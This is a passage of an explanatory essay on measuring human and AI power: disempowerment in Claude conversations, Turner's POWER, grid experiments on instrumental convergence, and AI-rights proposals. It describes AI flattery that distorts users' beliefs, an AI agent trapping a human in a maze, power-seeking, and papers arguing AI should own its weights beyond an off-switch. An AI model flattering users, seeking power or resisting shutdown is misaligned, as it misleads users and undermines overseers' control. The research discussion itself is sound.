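Suppose the person wants an umbrella on rainy days but not on dry ones. Without a forecast, the weather is like the hidden coin toss at the lamp, and the person has 0 bits of empowerment over whether their choice matches it. A screen that shows an accurate forecast raises this to 1 bit, while one that shows random messages leaves it at 0.

A screen that always shows the opposite of the truth also raises the control the person could have to 1 bit, because someone who knew about the reversal could do the opposite of what the screen advised, as with the reversed lamp switch. A person who trusts the screen gets it wrong every day. If the person obeys, the influence on their choice is 1 bit with all three screens. So one cannot tell information from deception by the number of bits, whether one measures the influence on the person or the control the person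 could have. Persuasion is even harder to distinguish, because it may change what someone wants without giving them any false belief about the weather.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into putting economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that doesn't express their view.

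In each case, the person can still write and submit a comment of their own. The definition is about outcomes, not capacities, so a person can become disempowered in this sense without losing any empowerment in bits. Deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, and neither is forgetting how to navigate by the stars once one has GPS. The test is hard to apply because it requires knowledge of a person's values, and a conversation rarely reveals enough about those values.

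### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

For this reason, Sharma and colleagues mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, or signs that a conversation could have such effects. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for potential distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and vulnerability. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

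Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three categories, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower but still above 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability.

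The rates varied by subject. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or action on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no distorted value judgments, but they warn that people may not notice such a change or may never return to report it.

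Flattery was the most common way of distorting beliefs. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, Claude confirmed it, and they built on the confirmation. Measures based on actual behaviour would all show little influence here, because an assistant that confirms whatever it hears gives replies that hardly vary and so carry almost no information, like the screen that always shows "umbrella". Its influence lies in the objection it could have made, which might have changed the person's mind, and only a capacity such as transfer empowerment would include that objection.

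The rates are best treated as rough. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show what the same people would have believed or done without Claude. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory after talking to Claude might have kept believing it after talking to a friend or to nobody. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated everything "mild" would fail only on the severe cases, which the headline figures are based on. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which also made the model that did the rating. The researchers say their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because so much harm would leave no trace in a conversation. That is plausible, but these events are so rare that even a small rate of false alarms could make the figures too high.

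In a separate analysis of conversations that users chose to rate, from late 2024 to late 2025, moderate or severe potential to disempower users became more common, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users also gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average. In Jaques and colleagues' games, the agents that messages influenced most earned higher rewards themselves, but a thumbs-up records only how a person feels about a conversation at the time. Developers often train assistants on such ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to score responses for being helpful, honest and harmless sometimes gave a higher score to the response with more potential to disempower.

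## Relative power, and when one side's gain is the other's loss

*Relative power* compares one side's power with the other's, as a difference, a ratio or a share of the total. Suppose humans go from 2 to 5 bits of empowerment over some years, while an AI system goes from 2 to 9. Humans can then reliably bring about 32 distinguishable outcomes instead of 4, while the AI system, which also started with 4, can bring about 512. Humans have gained power in absolute terms but lost it relative to the AI system.

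| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human and AI empowerment | 2 and 2 bits | 5 and 9 bits |
| Difference (human minus AI) | 0 bits | −4 bits |
| Ratio (human to AI) | 1 | 0.56 |
| Human share of the bits | 50% | 36% |
| Human and AI outcomes | 4 and 4 | 32 and 512 |
| Human share of the outcomes | 50% | 6% |

All the relative measures show a loss, but its size depends on the unit. Bits are a logarithmic unit, so a gap of 4 bits means the AI system can reach 2⁴ = 16 times as many outcomes.

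One measure can also change while the others stay the same. If humans go from 2 to 10 bits and the AI system from 4 to 12, the difference stays at −2 bits and the human share of the outcomes stays at 20%, but the human share of the bits rises from 33% to 45%. The share of bits is therefore hard to defend as a measure, because the weaker side appears to catch up whenever both sides multiply their options by the same factor.

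### When each kind of power matters

Absolute power is the right measure for problems in which people struggle with nature rather than with each other. For example, a village that wants to store enough water for a drought needs to know what its own people can do, and it makes no difference that an AI system elsewhere can do more.

Relative power matters in a fight, where each side's abilities work against the other's. It also matters for *positional goods*, whose value depends on rank. For example, a theatre has the same number of front-row seats however capable everyone becomes.

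Scholars of international relations have argued about this distinction for decades. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) describes one school that assumes states care mainly about their own gains and so expects cooperation, and another that assumes they care about gains relative to others and so expects conflict. But a state that cares only about its own land may still worry about relative power, because a neighbour's army could take that land.

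The same reasoning applies to bargaining. Powell (1996) links the probability of war to the gap between how two sides divide the benefits and how power is distributed between them. If they split a resource equally and a fight would on average leave each with half, neither has much reason to start one. If one side could expect 90% from a fight, it would gain 40 percentage points, so it will fight or demand concessions unless it expects to lose more than that in the fighting. Humans could therefore lose part of what they have even as their own abilities improve, if AI systems improve faster.

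*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) suggests that humans might stay wealthy while their relative influence shrinks, but that AI systems might also outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until necessities become unaffordable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also considers a future in which people are prosperous but have permanently lost influence over civilization's direction.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the debate over absolute and relative gains. India got less than it wanted when it accepted a status quo in which China kept what it had, and the goodwill that followed did not change that division. For humans and AI systems, it does seem more useful to ask which goods they would have to divide. One side's use of a field or a power station can prevent the other from using it, but both can use a cure for a disease.

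### Relative power as an objective

A developer who wants an AI system to protect human power has to choose one of these measures. Suppose one AI system has 9 bits of empowerment and helps humans have 5, for example by running hospitals, and a second system must decide what to do about the first.

| Option | Human bits | AI bits | Difference | Human share of the bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the AI system alone | 5 | 9 | −4 | 36% |
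| Cripple it, at great cost to humans | 1 | 4 | −3 | 20% |
| Switch it off carefully | 3 | 0 | +3 | 100% |
| Switch it off carelessly | 1 | 0 | +1 | 100% |

If the second system maximizes human bits, it leaves the first one alone. If it maximizes the difference or the share, it switches the first one off, although humans lose 2 bits. Maximizing the share also gives it no reason to be careful, because humans have 100% of the remaining power either way. Maximizing the difference favours care, but it also favours crippling the AI system over leaving it alone, even though humans then lose 4 of their 5 bits. The ratio is undefined when its denominator is zero.

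*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* discusses how human groups might compete with AI systems for long-term influence. It notes that groups that want others to have less may try to reduce total resources. A system that maximizes humanity's share would behave like such a group, even if its developers intended only to protect people.

There is still a case for destroying useful capabilities. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training agents only to do well at a shared task can concentrate power. If the most powerful agent then fails, or someone changes its goals, everyone who relied on it suffers. It might be reasonable to give up 2 bits to avoid that.

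*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines the power of individual humans over time. Under this kind of objective, a power gap between humans and AI matters only as far as it affects what humans can do. That is enough if the forecast of human power is right, because a correct forecast would already be lower if an AI system were going to use its 9 bits of empowerment against people next year. If the forecast is wrong, or someone retrains the system, a limit on the gap could offer protection that the objective alone does not. Relative power therefore seems more useful as a warning sign or a limit than as something to maximize.

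### Power as the ability to achieve goals

Bits count outcomes whether or not anyone wants them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead. They represent a goal by a *reward function* R, which gives each state a number, and they take a probability distribution D over such goals. V*_R(s) is the most reward an agent starting in state s could expect to collect under goal R, with reward at each step counting γ times as much as reward one step earlier (γ is between 0 and 1). Then

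POWER_D(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*_R(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can't control. The factor in front turns the total into a per-step average, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end can only get the dead end's reward, so its POWER is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, it takes the better one, and its POWER is 2/3. With n such states, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

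For humans with 32 outcomes and an AI system with 512, this gives 0.970 and 0.998, which are almost equal. But if each goal is to reach one particular outcome out of the 512, with everything else worth nothing, and humans can reach 32 of the same outcomes, the AI system has a POWER of 1 and humans have 0.06. A 4-bit gap can therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on how specific the goals are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on the choice of the distribution D. For example, if the only goal in D is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER.

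### POWER with several players

Under their usernames, midco and TurnTrout (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner extended the measure to several players. In their model, each player i privately learns its own goal t_i, everyone knows how likely each combination of goals is, and all players act once at the same time. Let σ be the list of all players' policies, and σ₋ᵢ the same list without player i's. If f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ) is the average payoff that action a_i gives player i when its goal is t_i, then

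POWER(i, σ) = average over t_i of [max over a_i of f_i(t_i, a_i, σ₋ᵢ)]

A player's POWER is what it could get on average by responding as well as possible to what the others do. The formula doesn't include the player's own policy. In the comments, Turner writes that he first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right.

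Stavrianos and Turner's theorem is about *constant-sum* games, in which the players' payoffs always add to the same total c, so that one player can gain only what others lose. (If c is 0, the game is *zero-sum*.) They prove that in every such game

sum over i of POWER(i, σ) ≥ c

and that the two sides are equal exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts from the fact that a player's best response yields at least as much reward as the policy the player actually follows. The sum of all players' POWER must therefore be at least the sum of the rewards they actually receive, which is c. The sums are equal only if every player is already playing a best response, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

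### The lamp as a contest

The staircase lamp becomes a constant-sum game if the human gets 1 point when it is on and the AI system gets 1 point when it is off. Each cell lists the human's points first, then the AI's.

| | AI chooses 0 | AI chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human chooses 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Human chooses 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The total c is 1, but the sum of the players' POWER depends on their policies.

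| Human's policy | AI's policy | Human's POWER | AI's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always 1 | Always 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Fair coin | Always 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Fair coin | 0 nine times in ten | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Fair coin | Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

If both always choose 0, the lamp is off and the AI system gets the point. The human still has a POWER of 1, because choosing 1 would turn the lamp on. Each player's POWER is calculated with the other's policy held fixed, so the sum counts the single point twice, just as summed empowerment counted the lamp's single bit twice. The double counting disappears when both players choose by tossing a coin, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

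Stavrianos and Turner suggest that POWER becomes increasingly scarce as agents get smarter. The theorem doesn't quite support this, because it shows where the sum is lowest but not how the sum changes as agents approach that point. Suppose the human tosses a coin while the AI system always chooses 0. If the human notices this and switches to always choosing 1, the human wins every round. But the human is now predictable too, so the AI's POWER rises from 0.5 to 1 and the sum rises from 1.5 to 2. Stavrianos proposes in the comments that improving your actions leaves your own POWER unchanged and lowers your opponents'. The definition guarantees the first part, but in this example the opponent's POWER rises.

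The theorem also doesn't describe one player taking POWER from another. In a two-player constant-sum game, each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium, so POWER can move between players in equilibrium only if the game changes. For example, if the AI system can see the human's switch before setting its own, it can copy the position and keep the lamp off. The human's POWER then falls from 0.5 to 0, and the AI's rises from 0.5 to 1.

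The theorem is also limited to cases where the payoffs add to c for every combination of goals the players might have. If the human sometimes wants the lamp on and sometimes off, the AI system must want the opposite each time, so the human's goal can be inferred from the AI system's. POWER averages over a range of goals, but with two players the theorem applies only if their goals are always exact opposites.

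### Objections in the comments

The commenter adamShimi was underwhelmed by the theorem, because it seemed obvious that playing better in a constant-sum game leaves others less room to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected the sum of POWER to be constant under all policies, and at first hadn't believed the theorem. On rereading, adamShimi saw that POWER measures how well each player could do if the other players' policies stayed fixed, and became somewhat more excited about it. But adamShimi also pointed out that using the definition requires working out what the other players will do. That is a serious practical problem if one of the players is an AI system whose policy nobody fully knows.

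Daniel Kokotajlo objected that, under this definition, total POWER is greater the worse everybody plays, although bad play doesn't make the players better off overall. He suggested instead measuring "useful power", each player's share of the total. In the lamp contest, each player's share is 50% whether both always choose 0 or both toss coins. Turner thought it misleading to turn a varying quantity into a constant one. His concern is reasonable, because shares add to 100% in every game, even one in which everyone gains. If power is a share, one side's gain is the other's loss by definition, so we learn nothing about the world by observing that trade-off.

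Another commenter, Ericf, thought "power" was the wrong word, since in sociology it means roughly how much you can change your environment, whereas POWER measures results. Turner answered that many philosophers use the word to mean the ability to do many different things. The objection still has some force, because if the lamp were stuck on, the human in the contest would have a POWER of 1 but no control over the lamp.

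Turner excluded the power that comes from committing first, as when a driver in a game of chicken tears off the steering wheel to force the other driver to swerve. The copy of Stavrianos's post on Turner's website now opens with a warning that the post treats reward functions as if they specified goals. Turner now considers this a misconception, because rewards in AI training shape a system without necessarily becoming its goals. The theorem still holds for players with payoffs, but applying it to a trained AI system requires evidence about what that system pursues.

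### Games in which both sides can gain

A commenter called Pattern asked whether POWER is also scarce in games that aren't constant-sum, and Stavrianos replied that this was a conjecture. The first step of the proof shows that, in any game, the sum of the players' POWER is at least their total expected payoff, and equals it in a Nash equilibrium. But the proof doesn't settle the conjecture, because that total, which is always c in a constant-sum game, can differ between equilibria in other games.

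Suppose a human and an AI system each choose between a joint project and working alone. Whoever works alone receives a reward of 2, whatever the other does. If both join the project, each receives 4, but if only one joins, that one receives 0.

| | AI joins | AI works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Human joins | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Human works alone | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players work alone, each has a POWER of 2, and this is a Nash equilibrium because neither can do better by switching. If both join, each has a POWER of 4, and this is also an equilibrium. Moving from the first equilibrium to the second doubles both players' POWER, so the game is *positive-sum*, meaning that all sides can gain at once. The difference in their POWER stays at 0 and each player's share stays at 50%, so no relative measure shows the improvement.

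A follow-up from the same project, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, looks for a number that would place any game between the two extremes of opposed and identical interests. Its main candidate is

α = (highest total payoff in any one outcome) − (sum of each player's highest payoff in any outcome)

If a single outcome gives everyone their best result, α is 0. It is negative when the players' favourite outcomes exclude each other. The lamp contest has α = 1 − 2 = −1, and the joint project has α = 8 − 8 = 0. But compatible interests don't ensure coordination, so two players with α = 0 can still end up working alone with half of what they could have had.

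The post gives α = −2 both for a zero-sum game much like the lamp contest and for a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by betraying the other but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. An agreement could help both players in the dilemma but not in the zero-sum game, so α does not distinguish the cases that matter most here. The post attributes the equal values to arbitrary choices of payoff sizes and leaves open α's connection to scarce POWER. With its payoffs for the dilemma, each player's POWER rises from 1 under mutual betrayal to 3 under mutual cooperation. This is more than the 2 each player receives when both cooperate, because POWER includes the option of betraying a partner who cooperates.

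Any comparison of POWER between players depends on the scale of their payoffs. Multiplying the AI system's payoffs in the lamp contest by 10 gives neither player a reason to act differently. But the AI's POWER in equilibrium becomes 5 while the human's stays at 0.5, and the game is no longer constant-sum. Measuring in bits avoids this problem because bits don't depend on payoffs.

Stavrianos expects that an AI system whose goals are roughly unrelated to human goals would have an incentive to compete with humanity for POWER. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the goals are neither identical nor exactly opposed (as in the lamp contest). Researchers have therefore used simulated grid worlds to study it.

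## Whether humans and AI agents with unrelated goals end up competing

*Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying intact and gathering resources. If it is true, two agents that want unrelated things could still fight over the means of getting them. A series of posts from 2022, *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, tests this in small simulated worlds and asks whether AI systems that learn faster than people would compete with them by default. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, report the largest of the experiments. (The second name is Simon Suo's username.)

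### A fast learner and a fixed one

Two agents, H (the human) and A (the AI system), move around a grid. At each step, they simultaneously each move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. A state is a pair of positions, so a 3 × 3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 states. A goal assigns each state a random reward between 0 and 1.

H learns first. For each goal it might have, it finds the best policy while A moves at random, which represents people before anyone has built a powerful AI system. The researchers then freeze H's policy and let A find the best policy for its own goal against it. The idea is that to a much faster learner, a slow one seems to stand still. They repeat this for many pairs of goals and calculate

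POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over both goals of [V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

Here V_H(s) is H's expected total reward from state s onwards, with future reward discounted by γ as in Turner's POWER. The formula for A is the same but uses A's rewards. A's policy is the best reply to H's, but H's policy was the best reply to an earlier agent that is no longer there. H's figure is therefore what H would get without ever adjusting to A, rather than the most H could get. This makes it closer to effective empowerment than to a measure of capacity.

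Each state now has two numbers, one for each agent. Harris and Suo measure *instrumental alignment* as the correlation between these numbers across all states. A correlation of 1 means states that are good for one agent are equally good for the other, relative to each agent's average. A negative correlation means states that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

### Results on the small grid

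When the agents always have identical goals, the correlation is exactly 1 by construction, because both collect the same reward at the same moment. H has slightly more POWER in a corner with A in the centre (0.921) than in the centre with A in a corner (0.914), because the centre offers the most options and A makes better use of them.

No experiment is needed for exactly opposed goals either. If A's reward is always 1 minus H's, then A's POWER is 1 minus H's in every state, so the correlation is −1. This is a constant-sum game, like the lamp contest.

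When the agents' goals were independent, so that knowing one revealed nothing about the other, the correlation between H's POWER and A's was about −0.5. H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner. A also had the most POWER in the centre, but H's position made almost no difference to A's POWER. The researchers call this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

They also mixed the two kinds of goals, so that the agents' goals were identical with some probability and independent otherwise. The correlation of POWER reached zero when that probability was about 0.2. This threshold depends on the method of mixing, so it doesn't show how similar human and AI goals would have to be in other settings. A correlation between goals can also be misleading, because two agents may agree about most outcomes while A's favourite is H's worst, and A will then steer towards that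 outcome.

### How an indifferent agent gets in the way

A smaller example makes it clearer why H loses anything to an agent that has no interest in harming it. Suppose each agent has one move left and a choice of two cells, so there are four possible outcomes. Each agent's reward for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1. H has to choose without knowing where A will go, while A knows H's policy and therefore where H will go.

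If A can't move, H takes the better of two outcomes and gets an average reward of 2/3. If A can move, each of H's cells could lead to either of two rewards, and H can only compare the averages. Averages differ less than single rewards, so H gains less by choosing between them, and its expected reward falls to 0.617. A's expected reward rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

A's options hurt H here in the same way the hidden coin toss did at the staircase lamp. H would get the same 0.617 if A moved at random. The calculation also seems to explain most of the result on the small grid. It gives a correlation of roughly −0.6 for agents that look only one step ahead on a 3 × 3 grid.

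### The maze

The larger world is a maze with 31 open cells and therefore 961 states. Harris and Suo used only independent goals here, and varied the planning horizon and whether the agents could occupy the same cell. With γ = 0.1, a reward loses 90% of its weight with each step of delay, so the agents barely look ahead. With γ = 0.99, a reward keeps half its weight after about 69 steps. When the agents couldn't share a cell, one could block the other's way.

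| Correlation of H's and A's POWER | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long horizon (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, but the ban on overlapping moved the correlation closer to zero for short-sighted agents and further from zero for far-sighted ones. For short-sighted agents, the ban makes each agent an obstacle to the other, so both have less POWER when they are adjacent, and this shared loss offsets part of the conflict. In one pair of states, H stands in the same cell in both, while A is either next to it in a corridor or away at a junction, where A has more options. When the agents could overlap, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction. When they couldn't, it was lower with A in the corridor (0.640) than with A at the junction (0.651).

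For far-sighted agents, the ban made matters worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right. A had the most POWER, and H had little, in exactly the states where H was in the corridor and A was close enough to shut it in. The researchers were surprised to see this advantage appear rather abruptly, somewhere above γ = 0.9. They describe this as an observation from trying different settings, not as a systematic result.

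A wants to trap H even though their goals are unrelated, probably because A's rewards depend on both agents' positions. If H is stuck in a corridor, A has more control over the pair of positions and can maintain one it prefers.

### What the grids assume

Because every pair of positions has its own random reward, each step A takes changes H's rewards for the cells around it. The agents' preferences are unrelated but concern one shared thing, as with two people of unrelated tastes who have to watch the same television. If each agent instead cared only about its own position, and the two could occupy the same cell, H's POWER would depend only on H's cell and A's only on A's, and the correlation across all pairs of cells would be exactly 0. The experiments therefore support the claim that agents with independent goals *about a shared situation* tend to value states in opposed ways, but not the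 broader claim that any two agents with independent goals do.

H's inability to adapt is another strong assumption. Real people would notice that A had stopped moving at random. Harris and Suo chose this set-up partly because it gives a definite answer, whereas two agents that adapt to each other can settle into several equilibria. The assumption may be reasonable for a far more capable AI system, but it is a poor fit for the years before such a system exists. The results also depend on the policy A follows while H learns. In early tests, H was easier to exploit if it had trained against a predictable A than against a random one.

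The correlation also shows the direction of a conflict but not its size. In the pair of maze states above, H loses 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 when A moves to the junction, but a correlation of −0.54 could occur with losses ten times larger or smaller. It can't show whether H would have been better off without A, because every state in the comparison includes A.

The researchers say their conclusions rest on anecdotal examples picked from hundreds of runs. They think the negative correlations are robust, but add that it would be good news if they were wrong. They released their software, POWERplay, so that others could check. Among other tests, they suggest replacing the evenly spread rewards with sparse ones, where most outcomes are worth little and a few are worth a lot, which is closer to the real distribution of rewards.

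### The case for trade

The agents in the grids can't talk, make promises or pay each other. In the example with one move left, if they could agree on whichever of the four outcomes had the highest total reward, each would get 0.712 on average, which is more than either gets without an agreement.

| One move left, two cells each | H's average reward | A's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| A can't move | 0.667 | 0.5 |
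| Both move, no agreement | 0.617 | 0.667 |
| Both agree on the highest total | 0.712 | 0.712 |
| A decides both moves | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The agreement is beneficial on average, but in a particular round it may require one agent to accept less than it could have gotten alone. That agent has a reason to comply only if there will be more rounds or if somebody can enforce the agreement.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose using law to supply both conditions. They expect human-level AI systems to have goals that people don't want, which would put humans and AI systems in strategic competition. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument, describes the starting point as a prisoner's dilemma in which betrayal means attacking the other side.

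Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for damage, all of which corporations already have. These economic rights could make humans safer because they allow a long series of small exchanges that benefit both sides, whereas a right not to be needlessly harmed, of the kind some animals have, would do little for human safety. They compare this to the way trade discourages war between states, and argue that the gains from trade far exceed those from war.

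Repetition can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side gets 2 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a cooperating partner gets 3 and leaves the partner with 0. Suppose also that one attack ends cooperation for good. Let δ be how much each side values the next round relative to the present one, allowing for any doubt that there will be one. Cooperation is then worth 2/(1 − δ) in total, and an attack is worth 3 now and 1 in each later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is 1/2 or more.

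The standard argument that people would still have something to sell to AI systems that are better at everything is based on *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or inspect 20 houses, while a person can write 1 report or inspect 1 house. To inspect a house, the AI system gives up writing 5 reports, while the person gives up only 1. If the person inspects a house in return for 3 reports, the person gets 3 reports for an hour's work instead of 1, and the AI system gives up 3 reports instead of 5.

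The total to be shared could also grow enormously. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* cites economists' estimates that AI workers could speed up progress on the scale of a new Industrial Revolution. Life in 2100 might then differ from life in 2025 as much as life in 1975 differed from life in 1800. The grid experiments can't provide evidence against such growth, because the maze and the range of rewards stay the same whatever the agents do.

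### Dividing the gains and ending the deal

The example of the houses doesn't settle how many reports are traded for each inspection. Any rate between 1 and 5 benefits both sides, but at 1.01 the person gains almost nothing, and at 4.99 the AI system gains almost nothing. The rate depends on who can more easily do without the deal, so relative power matters again here.

Comparative advantage also explains why trade can be better than no trade, but not why it would be better than seizure. If the AI system could take the person's land and electricity to run more copies of itself, that might be worth more to it than any inspection. The last row of the table above has the same problem, because an agent that can decide both moves gets 0.8 and would give up 0.088 by honouring the agreement.

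The calculation for repeated rounds depends on the same condition. It assumed that the victim of an attack could stop cooperating and leave the attacker with 1 in every later round. If a successful attack leaves the victim unable to respond, the attacker might get 3 in every later round, which beats 2 in every round whatever the value of δ. Salib and Goldstein could answer that a war would destroy much of what either side wants. This is a good answer as long as people can fight back or hold something that AI systems need, but it weakens as those systems come to depend on people less.

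*Against Coercion* (2026) considers a similar objection, that a superintelligent AI system might enter a social contract only because doing so is safest and most profitable at first. It replies in part that AI agents would also want protection from each other. That gives them a reason to keep some contract, but not necessarily one that includes people. States, for example, have often made treaties with each other that gave nothing to the people they ruled.

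Papers also disagree about whether humans should keep the power to switch AI systems off. *Against Coercion* holds that this power is the main reason an AI system would have to take over, so it would give AI systems inalienable ownership of their *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers they need to exist. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) agrees that mutually beneficial negotiation may require rights, but takes seriously the worry that such rights would outlaw the off-switch. It proposes weighing the rights of people and AI systems against each other under due process, as courts do when human rights conflict. The second proposal seems safer, though a court's ruling helps only if someone can still enforce it.

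Trade can itself shift that balance. People who specialize in inspecting houses and leave the reports to a partner may forget how to write them. A partner who can stop writing the reports would then have power over the inspectors, which is the kind of concentrated power that Li and Dennis warn about.

### How far such models predict behaviour

Both the grids and Turner's original theorems draw goals at random. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asks how much one can predict about an agent from that assumption. In his framework, a situation gives an agent more power if the agent can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. If one situation allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation widens the range in every direction, the agent is practically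 certain to choose it.

In most real choices, however, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them, with the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25%, with the others at about 8% each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which guarantees success instead of giving it a 92% chance. An agent that only wants one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict choices for every distribution of goals that treats the outcomes alike. The correlations in the grids come from one such distribution, and a different distribution might change them.

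It is easier to predict whether an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of gaining near-total control. Almost any agent would like to be able to bring about any outcome it chose, so such an agent has a strong incentive to seek that control. Tarsney thinks this argument may have relatively little predictive value in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for near-total control and trying to gain it is risky.

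He also leaves open when seeking power means taking it from others. In his example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, so every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when people want different things and won't defer. This fits the grids, where A never defers to H.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical. (Tarsney's paper is partly a reply to an earlier version of this critique.) Thorstad separates three claims that others tend to run together: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other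 things too.

Thorstad also objects to predicting what agents will do by counting their options. Turner and colleagues' theorems suggest that agents will tend to avoid shutdown because being shut down is a single state with no way out. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent can do things like count sheep but which it can never leave. By the same theorems, most agents would tend to enter Dreamland. If this seems silly because no sensible agent would care which sheep it is counting, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents want, and neither is the number of cells in a maze.

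Thorstad mainly argues that trained systems don't get their goals at random. A decently brought-up person is unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her across the street. This is right about the theorems, and it applies equally to the grids. As evidence that AI systems will turn out well, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused, giving good moral reasons. But a model's answer in a conversation is weak evidence of what an agent would do over months of work on its own. His argument also concerns catastrophe, whereas the grids concern much milder behaviour, such as an agent taking the junction because it is useful. An AI system could do a lot of this without aiming to disempower anybody.

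### What decides the sign

Whether one side's gain is the other's loss depends first on coupling, meaning whether one side's actions affect what the other cares about. If nothing the AI agent does affects anything the human cares about, the correlation between their gains is zero, however selfish the agent is. Once they are coupled, their goals matter most. Identical goals are enough to make them gain or lose together, and opposed goals are enough to make one side's gain the other's loss.

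Between those extremes, scarcity determines how much each side gives up to accommodate the other. In the example with four outcomes, A gave up 0.088 by accepting the agreed outcome instead of dictating, and H gained 0.212. If there were 100 possible outcomes, the agreement would give each of them about 0.94, while dictating would give A 0.99 and leave H with 0.5. By agreeing, A would give up only about 0.05, and H would gain 0.44. With more outcomes to choose from, it is easier to find one that suits both. A's incentive to dictate shrinks but never quite disappears, and a little concern for H, or a small loss from conflict, could be enough to outweigh it.

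Speed mostly affects which agent bears the loss. Without an agreement, the agent that adapts gets 0.667 and the one that doesn't gets 0.617. If H adapted instead, the figures would swap, and if neither agent could adapt, both would get 0.617. Speed probably matters more over longer horizons, because an agent that can work out the other's policy in advance also has time to reach the corridor entrance.

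## AI objectives that combine an agent's own empowerment with another's

In the grid experiments, the AI agent's objective gave no weight to what the human could do. A designer can change that by including the human's empowerment in the objective. Some of the first attempts were in video games, where the player often has a companion controlled by software. Programmers usually script these companions, which then behave foolishly in situations nobody foresaw. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton replaced the script with a single rule, *coupled empowerment maximization* (*Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*).

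### The companion's rule

For each action it could take, the companion calculates

score = α_P · E_P + α_C · E_C + α_T · E_T

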